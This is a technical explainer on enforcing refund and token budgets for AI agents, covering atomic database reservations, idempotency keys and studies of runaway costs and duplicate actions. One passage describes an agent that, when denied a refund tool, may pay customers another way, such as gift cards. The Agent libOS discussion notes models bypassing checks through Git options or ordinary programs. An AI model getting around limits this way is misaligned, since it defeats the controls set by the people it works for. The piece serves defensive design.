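Some budget features only send alerts. An email to a manager at the eighth refund doesn't prevent the eleventh, and an agent that makes four calls at once could reach 12 before the manager opens the message. An alert limits the damage only if someone responds faster than the agent acts. To tell an alert from a limit, an auditor can set the threshold to 1 in a test account and see whether the second action goes through. On an OpenAI or Anthropic account, the test should also show how long the provider takes to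 enforce a limit, since charges may accumulate in the meantime.

Features that do stop something differ in what they stop. Khan describes tools that pause an agent once its recorded spending crosses a threshold, and a payment service, ATXP, that rejects requests once the agent's wallet is empty. By default, LangChain blocks the excess tool calls and lets the model continue. This suits the support agent, which can still tell the customer that a member of staff will take over.

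If the model continues, though, it may find a way around the limit. Anthropic notes that when the SDK denies a tool call, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. A support agent that can also issue store credit or gift cards might pay the customer that way instead. The limit should cover every tool the agent can use to pay customers, or the shop should end the session at the tenth refund.

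### What users have reported

Khan collected incidents that show how budgets for model use fail in practice. They came from 21 GitHub projects that had agent-related tags, at least 1,000 stars, and either a budget setting or a report of runaway costs. Khan searched the projects' issue trackers for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", found 167 candidates, and kept 110. In 63 of these, a user described an actual overrun, and in 28, a maintainer acknowledged that a budget feature was missing or broken. Another 14 were requests for such a feature, and 5 were borderline.

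Khan sorted all 110 reports into eight groups by cause:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Costs that users could not see or measure correctly | 22 |
| Growing context (the text sent to the model with each call) | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to several subagents | 11 |
| Settings for the model provider that the framework silently dropped | 6 |
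| Images and other media that multiplied the cost | 6 |

The ranking is only a rough guide, because the two people who sorted the reports into groups had a Cohen's kappa of just 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only the cost visibility and media groups were reliable, at 0.78 and 0.65. The other groups overlap: a report of a subagent stuck in a retry loop in a framework with no budget could fit more than one. The raters agreed much better, at 0.84, on whether a report described a bug, a request or a maintainer's comment.

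Several reports describe limits that didn't work as users expected. In the framework Mastra, a token limiter didn't run on each pass through the agent's loop. In Pydantic AI, an example from the project's own documentation failed because it hit the default token limit, which is a false stop. Two reports about Anthropic's Claude Code describe a loop in the feature that shortens long conversations, and one of those users spent $235 in four days.

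Khan found no case in which a fix arrived before any user had paid for an overrun. This is partly because the method relied on bug reports, which people seldom file until an overrun has happened.

The collection can't show how often overruns occur because nobody knows how many agent sessions ran without one. It also includes no products with private issue trackers. Reports rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of people building agents grew too.

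Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without the search terms, to check whether those terms had created the pattern, and found qualifying reports in 12. This makes it less likely that the problem is confined to the original 21 projects. But one person did all the sorting, and many of the reports still needed a full reading. The result also doesn't measure how often agents overspend, because a project with a single overrun counts the same as one with overruns every day.

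## Reserve before acting, so that parallel calls share one count

The refund agent's specification has the limiter check the limit and reserve a unit in one step. If those are separate steps, other calls can run their own checks in between, which programmers call a check-then-act race. In the opening example, the gap between the steps lasted as long as a payment request, so all four calls read the same count of 8.

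A limiter has to check the ledger and update it in one indivisible step, before the request is sent. Making only the update atomic isn't enough. liter-llm, a Rust library for calling language models, adds up spending atomically, so no two additions can overwrite each other. Its documentation still warns that simultaneous requests may together exceed even a "hard" limit, because the library checks the total before each request and adds the cost after the response.

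### One conditional update

If the ledger is a row in a database, a single statement can do both jobs:

```sql
UPDATE ledger
SET    reserved = reserved + 1
WHERE  session_id = :session
AND    spent + reserved + unknown + 1 <= 10;
```

The database reports how many rows the statement changed. If it changed one row, the limiter has reserved a unit and the harness may send the refund. If it changed none, the limiter must refuse. A missing ledger row also gives a count of zero, so it stops refunds instead of allowing them without limit.

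PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation*, part of the manual for a widely used database, explains why this works when several calls arrive together. If one transaction (a group of changes that take effect together or not at all) is updating a row, a second update of that row waits. Once the first transaction commits, PostgreSQL tests the second statement's WHERE condition again on the new version of the row. With 8 refunds spent, the four calls from the earlier example now go like this:

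| Call | Spent | Reserved before the call | Total if admitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 9 | Admitted |
| B | 8 | 1 | 10 | Admitted |
| C | 8 | 2 | 11 | Refused |
| D | 8 | 2 | 11 | Refused |

Only the counting happens one call at a time. After reserving, A and B can send their payment requests in parallel, so the agent loses very little speed. The order in which the updates reach the database determines which two customers get refunds. If the shop cares which customers those are, the harness must submit the calls in the shop's preferred order.

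Small changes to the code bring the race back. An ordinary SELECT in PostgreSQL reads a snapshot of the data from when the query began and doesn't wait for other calls, so a program that reads the count and then runs an UPDATE without the condition lets all four calls through. A ledger with one row per refund has a subtler version of the problem. Two calls can each count 9 rows and insert a tenth, which makes 11, because they never write to the same row and so neither waits. PostgreSQL's manual has a similar example with two sums, where the Repeatable Read setting lets both transactions commit and only the strictest setting, Serializable, cancels one. Keeping the total in a single row avoids the problem under the default setting.

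Under the stricter settings, when two calls update the same row, the one that waited may get an error instead of a fresh check, and the program must then run its whole transaction again. If that transaction contains the payment request, repeating it could pay the customer twice. The harness should therefore commit the reservation before contacting the payment service, since a reservation that never committed can be repeated safely.

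Calls C and D still need a result. *Agentao* (2026) describes a program for running agents under set policies. For every refused call, the program returns an explicit result with an instruction not to attempt the same thing by other means. This also satisfies model providers whose software requires a result for every tool call. Agentao runs calls to the same tool instance one at a time, which would prevent the refund race within one harness, but not between two harness processes that share the session's ledger.

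A refusal can also be premature. If the payment service rejects B's refund, the total falls back to 9 and C would have fitted. The limiter can therefore refuse with "limit reached" when 10 refunds have been issued, and with "no unit free at present" when some of the 10 are only reserved. In the second case, the harness can wait for A and B to finish before it passes the customer to a member of staff.

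### Reserve, confirm and cancel

A reservation has to end as either a charge or a free unit. The usual design gives the limiter three operations and keeps a small record for each refund beside the totals:

```text
reserve(refund):
    begin transaction
        create a record for this refund, state "reserved"
        run the conditional update
        if it changed no row: roll back and return REFUSED
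    commit
    return ALLOWED

confirm(refund):        # the payment service reports success
    begin transaction
        change the record from "reserved" to "spent"
        if a record changed: reserved - 1, spent + 1
    commit

cancel(refund):         # the payment did not happen and cannot happen later
    begin transaction
        change the record from "reserved" to "cancelled"
        if a record changed: reserved - 1
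    commit
```

The record makes it safe to call an operation twice. Without it, cancelling A's refund twice would lower the reserved total twice and release the unit that B is holding. The limiter could then admit an eleventh refund. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler list four properties their ledger must guarantee: repeatable confirmation, crash recovery, correct totals at every level and no overdraft. A timeout alone doesn't justify cancelling, so a unit with an unknown outcome stays in the count.

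Mohammadi and Bindschaedler trace this pattern to database research, including a 1986 method for setting aside part of a shared quantity while a transaction is unfinished. *Atomix* (2026) adapts a related pattern, Try-Confirm-Cancel, to agents' tool calls. It is designed for agents that pursue several plans in parallel and keep one, where the abandoned plans may already have changed something outside the agent. If each plan reserves before it acts, the harness can cancel the reservations of an abandoned plan that hasn't yet sent anything.

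### Preflight checks and durable reservations

Some systems check the budget before an action without setting anything aside. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, the software layer between an agent and the resources it uses, that separates preflight checks from durable reservations. A preflight check rejects an action that would exceed the budget but holds no quota. For a durable reservation, the runtime writes the action's maximum usage to the database before the action starts and adjusts it to the actual usage afterwards. With 8 refunds spent, a preflight check would pass all four of the support agent's parallel calls, but reservations would stop two of them.

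Agent libOS handles an outside action in three stages:

1. Prepare. One database transaction checks the permissions again, makes the reservation and records what the runtime is about to do.
2. Dispatch. Just before contacting the outside service, the runtime checks that nothing relevant has changed, such as the permission or the target.
3. Settle. The runtime records the outcome and replaces the reserved maximum with the observed usage.

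If the runtime can establish that the action never started, it releases the reservation. If the action may have happened and no better measurement exists, it counts the full reserved maximum as used. A failed settlement can't undo a payment already made, so the reservation stays in the database for the recovery process to find. The recorded amounts aren't an exact bill. For a model call, for example, Agent libOS reserves one call and a maximum number of tokens, and treats any network retries as part of that call.

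A preflight check is still useful for refusing early. Suppose a manager must approve refunds above $200. If the limiter reserves a unit before asking the manager, that unit may sit idle for hours while the agent refuses other customers. If it waits for the manager's answer, another refund may take the last unit first. The shop can run a preflight check before asking, so that managers don't review refunds the limit already rules out, and reserve the unit after approval. An approved refund can still be refused if no units are left by then. Agent libOS similarly repeats its checks after a person approves an action, and the action still needs enough budget to proceed.

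### Several limits at once

When a refund counts against limits for the session, its workflow and the whole organisation, the limiter must reserve a unit in all three ledgers or in none:

```text
reserve_all(refund, [session, workflow, organisation]):
    begin transaction
        for each ledger in the list:
            run the conditional update with that ledger's limit
            if it changed no row: roll back and return REFUSED
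    commit
    return ALLOWED
```

Suppose the session has used 8 of 10 refunds, the returns workflow 149 of 150 and the organisation 612 of 1,000. Of four simultaneous calls, the limiter now admits only one, because the workflow has one refund left. It must also roll back any session reservations made for the other three. Otherwise, the session's ledger would soon show 10 after only 9 refunds, and the agent would refuse customers it could serve from the next day's workflow budget. Checking all three ledgers first and then updating them in separate transactions would bring back the original race.

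Every transaction should update the ledgers in the same order. Otherwise two transactions can each lock a row that the other needs, and neither can proceed. Starting with the session and ending with the organisation also keeps the organisation's row, which is the busiest, locked for the shortest time.

That row is the main drawback of nesting, because every refund in the company has to update it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler measured a median of 2.6 microseconds for a reservation and confirmation across three levels, and 32 threads sharing one top-level ledger completed a few hundred thousand of these cycles per second. But they kept the ledger only in one computer's memory. A ledger that survives crashes must write to storage at each update, and one spread over several machines must also coordinate them, so real systems will be much slower. The slowdown hardly matters for refunds, because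 a payment request takes far longer than a database update.

Intermediate limits also protect agents from one another. In one of Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulations, a well-behaved workflow got only 48% of its work through when it shared a budget with a rogue one. A workflow-level limit of 60% of the total raised this to 89%, and the overall limit still held. Agent libOS builds the same hierarchy from the agents themselves. It applies each charge to the process that acted and to all its ancestors, so a helper's usage also counts against the agent that started it.

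### The only path to the tool

None of this works if a refund can go out without a reservation. Zhang argues that the check belongs in the component that touches the resource, not just in a wrapper around one tool. The support agent might have a refund tool with a well-built limiter, a cancellation tool that refunds the order automatically, and a general tool for running commands on a machine that stores the payment service's password. The limiter would count only the refunds made through the refund tool.

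Hiding a tool from the model doesn't withhold permission to use it either. In Agent libOS, the list of tools the model sees is separate from the list other code can call, and neither list decides what an agent may do. Zhang's example of a leaky wrapper is one around Git, the program developers use to track code changes. Git has so many options and configuration files that a model free to choose Git's arguments can run other programs indirectly, even if the wrapper blocks the obvious options. Agent libOS instead offers the model a fixed set of Git operations.

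In the shop, only the limiter's process should hold the payment service's credentials. The harness sends each refund request to the limiter, which reserves a unit and forwards the request. An auditor can check this by listing every program that can read those credentials. The model shouldn't be able to edit the ledger, choose the session identifier or state what an action costs. If Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's pricing system can't identify an action, it charges the highest rate that might apply.

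In Zhang's test suite, Agent libOS allowed none of the 119 unauthorised effects the tests looked for and refused none of the 119 permitted ones. The suite follows fixed plans and covers only the cases its designer thought of, so it is stronger evidence that the checks work than that they can't be bypassed. Zhang notes that an agent with separate permission to run ordinary programs can bypass the checks by using those programs to start Git directly.

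*Atomix* depends on the same condition. Existing tools need no changes, provided that every call goes through its adapters.

### When the cost is not known in advance

A refund always uses one unit, and the amount of money is usually in the request. If a tool works out the amount itself, for example by refunding whatever remains on an order, the limiter can reserve the order's full price. Model calls are harder because nobody knows how long a response will be until the model has written it. The safe approach is to reserve the most the call could cost and return what it didn't spend afterwards.

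*BOSS* (2026), a method for generating several answers to a question and choosing among them within a token budget, uses this rule:

> tokens used so far + prompt tokens + maximum output tokens ≤ budget

Since the response can't be longer than the maximum, a call that passes the check can't exceed the budget. But the formula doesn't count calls in progress, so on its own it suits calls made one at a time. For example, if 700 tokens of a 1,000-token budget are used and each call has a 100-token prompt and a 150-token maximum response, one call could bring the total to 950. Two simultaneous calls would both pass the check and could bring it to 1,200. A limiter for parallel calls must also count the tokens it has reserved for other calls in progress.

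Amazon uses the same approach for customers' quotas on its model service, which limit tokens per minute and per day. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, the service deducts the input tokens plus the maximum output when a request starts, then returns what the request didn't use. A long response can still use more than was first deducted, because the final count multiplies output tokens by a "burndown rate" that can be above 1. On another Amazon endpoint, a request that sets no maximum reserves the model's own maximum, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*. Developers who leave the setting out may therefore reach their quota even though their requests use few tokens.

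Khan measured how much this caution costs. Khan's default method estimates the prompt's tokens from its length in bytes and doubles the result. The doubling has a reason: in the worst case Khan found, a request with nested tool descriptions, the provider counted 1.88 times as many tokens as the plain estimate. Three ways of estimating gave these results:

| Estimate | Reserved amount relative to actual cost | Added delay per call |
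|---|---|---|
| Length in bytes, doubled | 6.20 times on average; median 2.51 | None to speak of |
| Adjusts to earlier calls | Median 2.11 times | None to speak of |
| Exact token count before each call | About 1.0 to 1.1 times | 939 to 1,749 milliseconds on average |

The default's average is far above its median because a minority of calls reserved many times what they cost. Khan calculates that a company running 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each would set aside about $3,000 a day to spend $500. The excess matters most when the company pays its provider in advance. Otherwise it exists only in the ledger, but the limiter still refuses calls because of it.

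In a small trial, Khan added the budget to Rig, a Rust framework for building agents, and gave one agent 40 tasks and $0.05. The limiter allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, with $0.0404 spent. At the average cost so far, the remaining $0.0096 would have paid for about five more tasks. But the limiter was reserving 5.64 times the actual cost, or roughly $0.010 per task, which was more than was left. Over-reservation does the most harm near the end of a budget and harms small budgets more than large ones.

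A reservation based on the ordinary output maximum can still be too small, because some models produce hidden reasoning tokens that the provider charges for but the maximum doesn't cover. Khan puts them at 5 to 50 times the visible output. Providers offer separate settings to cap these tokens, and the reservation must include that cap.

The other assumption is that the provider reports usage correctly, because the limiter uses the report to calculate how much of the reservation to return. Khan simulated a provider that reported half of the true cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their budget. When the provider reported a fifth, every session exceeded its budget, by 138% on average. Comparing the ledger with the true bill after every three calls cut the average excess to 23%. A limiter that never returns the unused part doesn't need the report, but it counts every call at its maximum.

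### Three subagents on one budget

Khan's experiment with three workers, which the opening example of the race drew on, also tested repairs. Each worker was a subagent that made one model call, with an estimated cost of 31 units. Khan repaired the code in three ways and ran one of them with two budgets, 30 times in each case:

| Version | Budget | Calls admitted | Units spent | Runs over budget |
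|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 |
| Python, lock around check and reservation | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Rust, budget split equally | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, budget split equally | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column aren't equally informative. With a budget of 100, three calls using 69 units would have been safe without any protection. The shared Rust version had a much shorter prompt that used 1 unit per call, so it couldn't have exceeded the budget either, although admitting only one call shows that its lock worked. The equal split at 60, described earlier, stayed within budget by refusing everyone. Only the Python lock let calls through and stayed within budget under conditions where the unprotected code exceeded it.

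The lock admitted only one call because two reservations of 31 units come to 62, more than the 60 available. Two calls actually use only 46, so the second refusal was a false stop. Khan's subagents gave up at once. If they had waited for the first call to finish, another could have run, because the limiter then returned 8 unused units, leaving 37, enough for another reservation.

Agents that share a budget can get unequal portions of it. When Khan ran four subagents at the same time in Rig, they spent $0.0400 in total, within their $0.05 limit, but they got 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls because the limiter served requests in the order they arrived. Dividing the budget in advance would have been fairer, but the shares might have been too small to use.

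Khan found no need for special machinery with a single agent. A four-line Python counter with the same estimates stayed within budget in all 30 runs, as the Rust version did. The comparison applies to an agent that waits for each reply before making the next call. The support agent can make four calls at once, so it has the same problem as the subagents even when it works alone.

### Locks, database conditions and ownership types

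A lock lets only one piece of code at a time enter a protected section. The unprotected Python program ran in a single thread but still had a race, because Python could switch to another subagent whenever one was waiting for a model's reply. A single-threaded program like this can prevent the race without a lock if it reserves before that wait and doesn't wait between the check and the reservation. A program with several threads needs the lock.

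Another approach uses Rust, whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. Khan used this to build a budget that code can't copy. Spending from the budget or splitting it uses up the old value and produces a new one. Khan wrote three Rust versions of the faulty program. One shared a budget between two subagents, one copied it, and one used it again after splitting it, and the compiler rejected all three. The arithmetic that enforces the limit still happens while the program runs, but the compiler stops a programmer from breaking the sharing rule by mistake.

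| Mechanism | What it prevents | What a careless programmer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | Two calls checking the count at once, wherever the code takes the lock | Skip the lock in one place; release it before recording the reservation; start a second process with its own lock |
| Database condition | A reservation that would exceed the limit, from any process that uses the statement | Read first and update without the condition; ignore the number of rows changed; reserve after paying |
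| Rust ownership | Copying a budget, spending it twice or using it after handing it on | Create a second budget; call the tool without one; use an ordinary shared counter instead |

Code written in Rust can still let parallel calls exceed a limit. Rust's *Data Races and Race Conditions* explains that the language prevents data races, in which threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes to it, but not race conditions in general, where the result depends on which thread runs first. Checking a limit and then updating the count in a separate step creates a race condition of this general kind. liter-llm is written in Rust, and its calls can exceed the limit under load. Khan's protection applies only to code that uses the special budget type. Khan also restricts which files may create a budget, because any code that can create one can get around the limit.

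Ordinary locks and Rust's ownership rules also work only within one process. The support agent's session includes subagents and resumed runs that may be on other machines, so its limiter should use the database condition. The shop can add a constraint to the ledger table to reject any row with a total above 10. If a programmer later writes an update without the condition, the database will still reject any change that would take the total above 10, and the harness will get an error before it contacts the payment service.

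## Give each action one key, so that retries count once

The conditional update stops four calls from sharing two units, but a retry after a lost reply can still pay the same refund a second time. The formula for the limit relies on each reserved unit covering at most one payment. An idempotency key ensures this, because the payment service carries out requests with the same key at most once.

### What the receiver does with a key

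Suppose the harness requests a $20 refund on an order and attaches a new key. The payment service looks the key up before doing anything else, and there are five possible results:

1. The key is new. The service stores it with the request's arguments, makes the refund and saves the response.
2. An earlier request with the same key is still running. The service returns a conflict error, and the harness should wait and send the same key again.
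3. The earlier request has finished. The service returns the saved response and pays nothing.
4. The key is known but the arguments differ, for example because the amount is now $25. The service returns an error and pays nothing.
5. The service has deleted the key because of its age. It treats the request as new and pays again.

Stripe follows this pattern in version 1 of its API, which includes most of its functions. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old. It therefore advises developers to retry only within 24 hours of the first attempt. After that, they should stop and find out what happened. A support session that waits two days for a customer's reply lasts longer than that, so the harness should record when it first sent each refund.

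Once Stripe starts to carry out a request, it saves the response even if it is an error, such as a 500, the general code for a server fault. The refund may exist despite the 500, but repeating the key only returns the same 500. Stripe tells developers to treat the outcome as unknown and not to try a new key until they have settled it, by looking up the refund or by waiting for a webhook event (a message Stripe sends to the shop's server when something changes). Until then, the unit stays in the ledger's unknown group. Stripe doesn't save errors that occur before it starts work. If it rejected the request because too many arrived at once, the harness can resend it later with the same key. A request corrected for an invalid argument needs a new key because its arguments have changed.

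Version 2 treats failures differently. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, a repeat within 30 days counts as the same request, and if the first attempt failed, Stripe tries the work again and returns the new result. If a limiter releases a unit because a version 2 request failed, a forgotten retry with the same key may then succeed without counting against the limit. Before releasing the unit, the limiter must make sure that nothing will send that key again.

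A developer who writes the receiving tool has to avoid two bugs. First, if two copies of a request arrive together, the tool can find the key missing for both. This is the check-then-act race again, so the tool must look up and store the key in one step. Second, a crash between paying and storing the key leads to a second payment on retry if the tool pays first, or can leave a key with no payment if it stores the key first. Munjal's slides for the MCP Dev Summit, a conference about agent tools, give the example of a refund tool that saves the effect and the key in one database transaction. That works when the effect is a row in the tool's own database. When another company moves the money, the tool has to pass the key on to that company.

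### Promises and hints

Stripe's rules guarantee how a particular service behaves, with a stated time limit. The two other descriptions of idempotency that a developer is likely to come across guarantee less.

One is a proposed standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical rules. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, define a standard place in a web request for the key. It is still a draft. In IETF documents "must" marks a requirement and "should" allows exceptions, and most of what the draft asks of the receiver is a "should":

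| Situation | Stripe, version 1 | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Carries out the request and saves the response | Should process it normally |
| Repeat while the first is running | Conflict error (409) | Should return a conflict error (409) |
| Repeat after the first has finished | Saved response, even if it was an error | Should respond as if the user's intent had been carried out |
| Same key, changed arguments | Error | Should return an error (422) |
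| Key too old | Treated as a new request, after at least 24 hours | Receiver sets the expiry rule and must publish it |

The draft has not settled how a receiver should answer a retry of a finished request. In the previous year's draft, Jena and Dalal (2025) had the receiver return the earlier result, whether success or error, as Stripe's version 1 does. The new wording also allows version 2's approach, and the draft lists the point as open for discussion. Jena and colleagues also warn that a client can't assume an unfamiliar server will honor the key. A harness that adds the header to every request may therefore be unprotected with some tools and receive no error showing this. Even services that support keys put them in different places. PayPal uses its own header name, and Square recommends a field in the request body.

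The other description is in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool's developer can set a field called "idempotentHint" to true, which means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. The field is false by default. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's own blog, gives "safe to retry on failure" as an example of what a harness might conclude from the field, but stresses that it is only a hint. A server can set it incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose, so a harness must not rely on it unless the server is trusted. According to the blog, if a field is useful only when it is accurate, the guarantee belongs in software that enforces it. A refund limit needs that enforcement, because one wrong hint can cause a second payment. An auditor can check a tool by sending the same call twice in a test account and counting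 the refunds.

MCP gives each request an identifier, but it can't serve as the key. Under the July 2026 version, described in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a harness whose connection breaks while a tool is responding must resend the call with a new identifier. In the same version, the harness also resends calls during normal operation. When a tool needs more information partway through, it returns an interim result, and the harness repeats the original call with the answers attached. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". A refund tool on MCP therefore needs a key among its ordinary arguments, and the harness should fill it in.

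### How far a careful model gets without keys

A model might do without keys by checking whether the first refund went through. The simulated services in which Li tested this form a benchmark called LIMBO, which injects 12 types of fault. The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models, run in three production harnesses and a minimal one. For the faults below, the refund, charge, post or other action did happen, so a second one was a duplicate:

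| Fault | What the agent receives | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply is lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service acts but reports a fault | Error 500 | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit: the service acts after the agent has stopped waiting | Timeout | 56% | About 70% |
| Redelivery: the network delivers the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

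These rates cover only episodes with the fault, so they don't predict how often a working agent would duplicate an action. Episodes without a fault had no duplicates.

After a lost reply, a lookup shows that the action was carried out, but after a late commit it finds nothing. When a tool's description said that new records could take two minutes to appear, some agents waited two minutes from the error, although the original request might not have been carried out by then. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late-committing action duplicated it. With redelivery, the agent sees an ordinary success, so it has no reason to do a lookup.

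Agents duplicated more actions when they had a lookup that they trusted too much than when they had none. Frontier models duplicated 28% of actions when they could check an up-to-date list, but only 13% when they had no way to check, because they asked a human operator instead in 87% of those episodes.

LIMBO's refund tool doesn't need a key because it refunds a charge in full, and a second attempt returns an error because nothing is left to refund. The duplicates came from charges, posts, emails and similar actions. A shop that only refunds whole orders gets the same protection from its payment service, but partial refunds aren't protected, so a $20 refund sent twice on a $100 order pays out $40.

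### Why looking and waiting can't be enough

Li also proves that more checking cannot solve this problem. When a request without a key times out, the network may have dropped it, or it may still be on its way, in which case the service will pay after a delay *d*. Until that payment becomes visible, every lookup gives the same answer in both cases, so a harness that relies only on what it observes must act the same way in both.

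Now suppose the rule always gets the customer paid within a time *T* when the request was dropped. The only way to do that is to send the request again by then. Let λ be the time a payment takes to show up in a lookup. If

> *d* > *T* + λ

the rule also sends again in the history where the first request is still travelling. Both payments go through. Waiting longer before the retry makes *T* larger, but a larger *d* defeats it again.

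This argument leaves two options. The agent can pass the customer to a member of staff instead of completing the task on its own. Or, if the service guarantees a maximum delay, the harness can wait that long, plus λ, and then check. Few services publish such a maximum.

Li measured the effect of waiting, first with late requests that always arrived after 90 seconds, then with delays spread between 40 seconds and two hours. "Exactly once" is the share of episodes in which every required action happened once and no action happened twice. A dash means Li didn't run that combination.

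| Method | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Minutes per episode | Exactly once, varied delay | Minutes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute, then look | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes, then look | 99% | 3.8 | – | – |
| Wait 5 minutes, then look | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour, then look | – | – | 84% | 49.9 |
| Every tool accepts a key | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |

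When the delay is short and known, waiting works better than keys do in the way agents use them. When delays vary, even an hour's wait does worse than keys and takes more than 50 times as long. The figures depend on the spread of delays Li chose, but the proof holds for any service that sets no maximum delay.

### Better models or better tools

The table of faults supports two opposite conclusions. One is that better models will solve the problem. Frontier models have almost stopped making duplicates after lost replies, and the model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates among faults that a lookup could resolve. The model made some difference even for late commits, where GPT-6 Astra duplicated in 25% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%. In one of Li's examples, Astra asked the human operator what had happened, while Opus looked, found nothing and posted again.

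But this care depends on things a developer might change without thinking of refunds. Li's tasks ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. Without it, six models' duplicates after late commits rose from 58% to 71%. In another test, Li added a safety layer that told the model it would check before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator less often, and its duplicates after late commits rose from 50% to 71%, because the safety layer couldn't detect requests in transit either. Adding a library that retries automatically, before the model gets any sign of a problem, cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%.

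For late commits and redelivery, 81% of the explained variation came from whether the tool made repetition harmless, and 8% came from the model. Redelivery rates were nearly the same for every frontier model because the model sees only a success. Li then changed the tools so that every action that could be duplicated accepted a key. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4% with no other change. For one model tested in all four harnesses, duplicates fell from about 36% to zero in each.

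The tool therefore has to provide the guarantee. This is even more important for a limit, which exists partly because the model may misbehave. If the count relies on the model's caution, it fails when the model misbehaves. Careful models are still useful where a tool offers no key. The model should then stop and ask a person, which takes staff time, and no model in Li's tests did this reliably.

### A new token for an old decision

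A shop that uses single-use permission tokens instead can still pay a refund twice. Someone approves the refund, the system issues a token that works once, and the payment tool rejects any token it has already seen. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this fails. A user approves a $500 transfer, the agent uses the token and the money moves, but the reply gets lost. The agent then requests the transfer again. The system has recorded only that the first token was used, so it issues a second one for the same approval. The payment tool accepts the second token because it is new, and the user pays $1,000 in total.

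They measured how often agents ask again. Models from three families attempted 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and changes to passwords, with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three runs of each combination. In 39.8% of the 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action a second time:

| Uncertain outcome | Runs with a repeated proposal |
|---|---|
| Lost reply | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
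| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Handover to another agent, or restart | 24% |

The 58% and Li's 0.5% for lost replies measure different things. Xu and colleagues counted requests to act, before any safeguard had allowed or blocked them, whereas Li counted actions that took effect a second time. Proposing an action again is also reasonable when the first attempt may have failed. A system should therefore expect repeated proposals as a normal part of running an agent.

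Their remedy, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of each approval, identified by the action and the user's confirmation. The action includes the user, the operation, all its arguments and the thing it acts on. A second request for the same action under the same confirmation finds the existing record and gets no new permission. Each permitted use then goes through three states:

1. Issued. The permission exists, and nobody has begun to use it. The user can still withdraw it.
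2. Prepared. One worker has claimed the use in a single indivisible step, so a second worker that tries at the same moment fails. CapLease computes the idempotency key here, and only then may the request leave.
3. Committed. The tool has returned a receipt carrying the same key, and the record is closed.

If no receipt arrives, the use stays prepared, and any later attempt sends the same key. This works because CapLease computes the key from facts that don't change between attempts:

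> key = H(record identifier, number of the use, tool)

where H is a hash function, which turns the same input into the same short code every time. In the shop's ledger a prepared use corresponds to a reserved unit, or an unknown one after a timeout, and a committed use to a spent one.

A baseline that recorded only used tokens issued a new token for all 4,036 repeated proposals, while CapLease issued no new tokens for them. Both results follow from the designs, so they illustrate the mechanism more than they test it. A comparison with a plain server-side ledger is more useful. The ledger kept the same records and gave the same protection without giving the agent a token describing the permission. A shop that already has a ledger can add these records to it and doesn't need a new kind of token.

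Like any such scheme, CapLease depends on two conditions. First, the receiving tool must treat calls with the same key as one call. If it doesn't, CapLease still limits how many uses it admits, but one admitted use can take effect twice. Second, the system must recognise when two calls mean the same thing, even if the model words them differently. Rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent calls treated as different from 13.9% to 0.9%, and merged none of 324 pairs of different calls.

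CapLease also lets one approval cover several uses, and tests with up to 10 uses per approval found none beyond the number allowed. But those uses all repeat one action with the same arguments. Refunds to ten customers are ten different actions, so the session's limit still needs its own count.

### The harness makes the key

The key must stay the same across every attempt at one refund and differ between refunds. A model is a poor choice for generating it because it writes its arguments afresh each time. In Li's tests, agents rarely changed the key when they retried, but some did, for example by adding "-retry1", which turns a safe repeat into a new request. After late commits, agents reused the original key 432 times without a duplicate and changed it twice, producing a duplicate both times. More often, they sent the first attempt without a key, which happened 56 times and led to duplicates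 in 68% of those cases. A subagent that takes over a task may also never have seen the first key.

The harness doesn't have these problems if it creates one key per intended refund, but it needs a way to tell when two calls are the same refund. It could base that decision on several things:

| Key based on | Library resends the request | Model calls the tool again for the same refund | Customer is owed a second refund of the same amount |
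|---|---|---|---|
| A new random value per attempt | Pays twice | Pays twice | Pays, correctly |
| The identifier of the tool call | Pays once | Pays twice | Pays, correctly |
| The arguments (order and amount) | Pays once | Pays once | Refuses, wrongly |
| A claim number from the shop's own system | Pays once | Pays once | Pays, correctly |

Stripe's own software generates keys that cover its automatic retries, but Stripe tells developers to create and save a key themselves if they retry across separate calls, as happens when the model repeats a tool call. Under version 2, Stripe also generates a key for any request that lacks one, but these keys don't link two requests that the harness sends separately.

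A claim number works best as the key because it identifies the reason for the payment. When a customer reports a missing parcel, the shop's system opens a claim. The refund tool accepts an order and an item, and the harness looks up the matching claim. If the model could supply the claim number, it could present an old refund as a new one. If two parcels from the same order go missing, the customer has two claims and can receive two $20 refunds.

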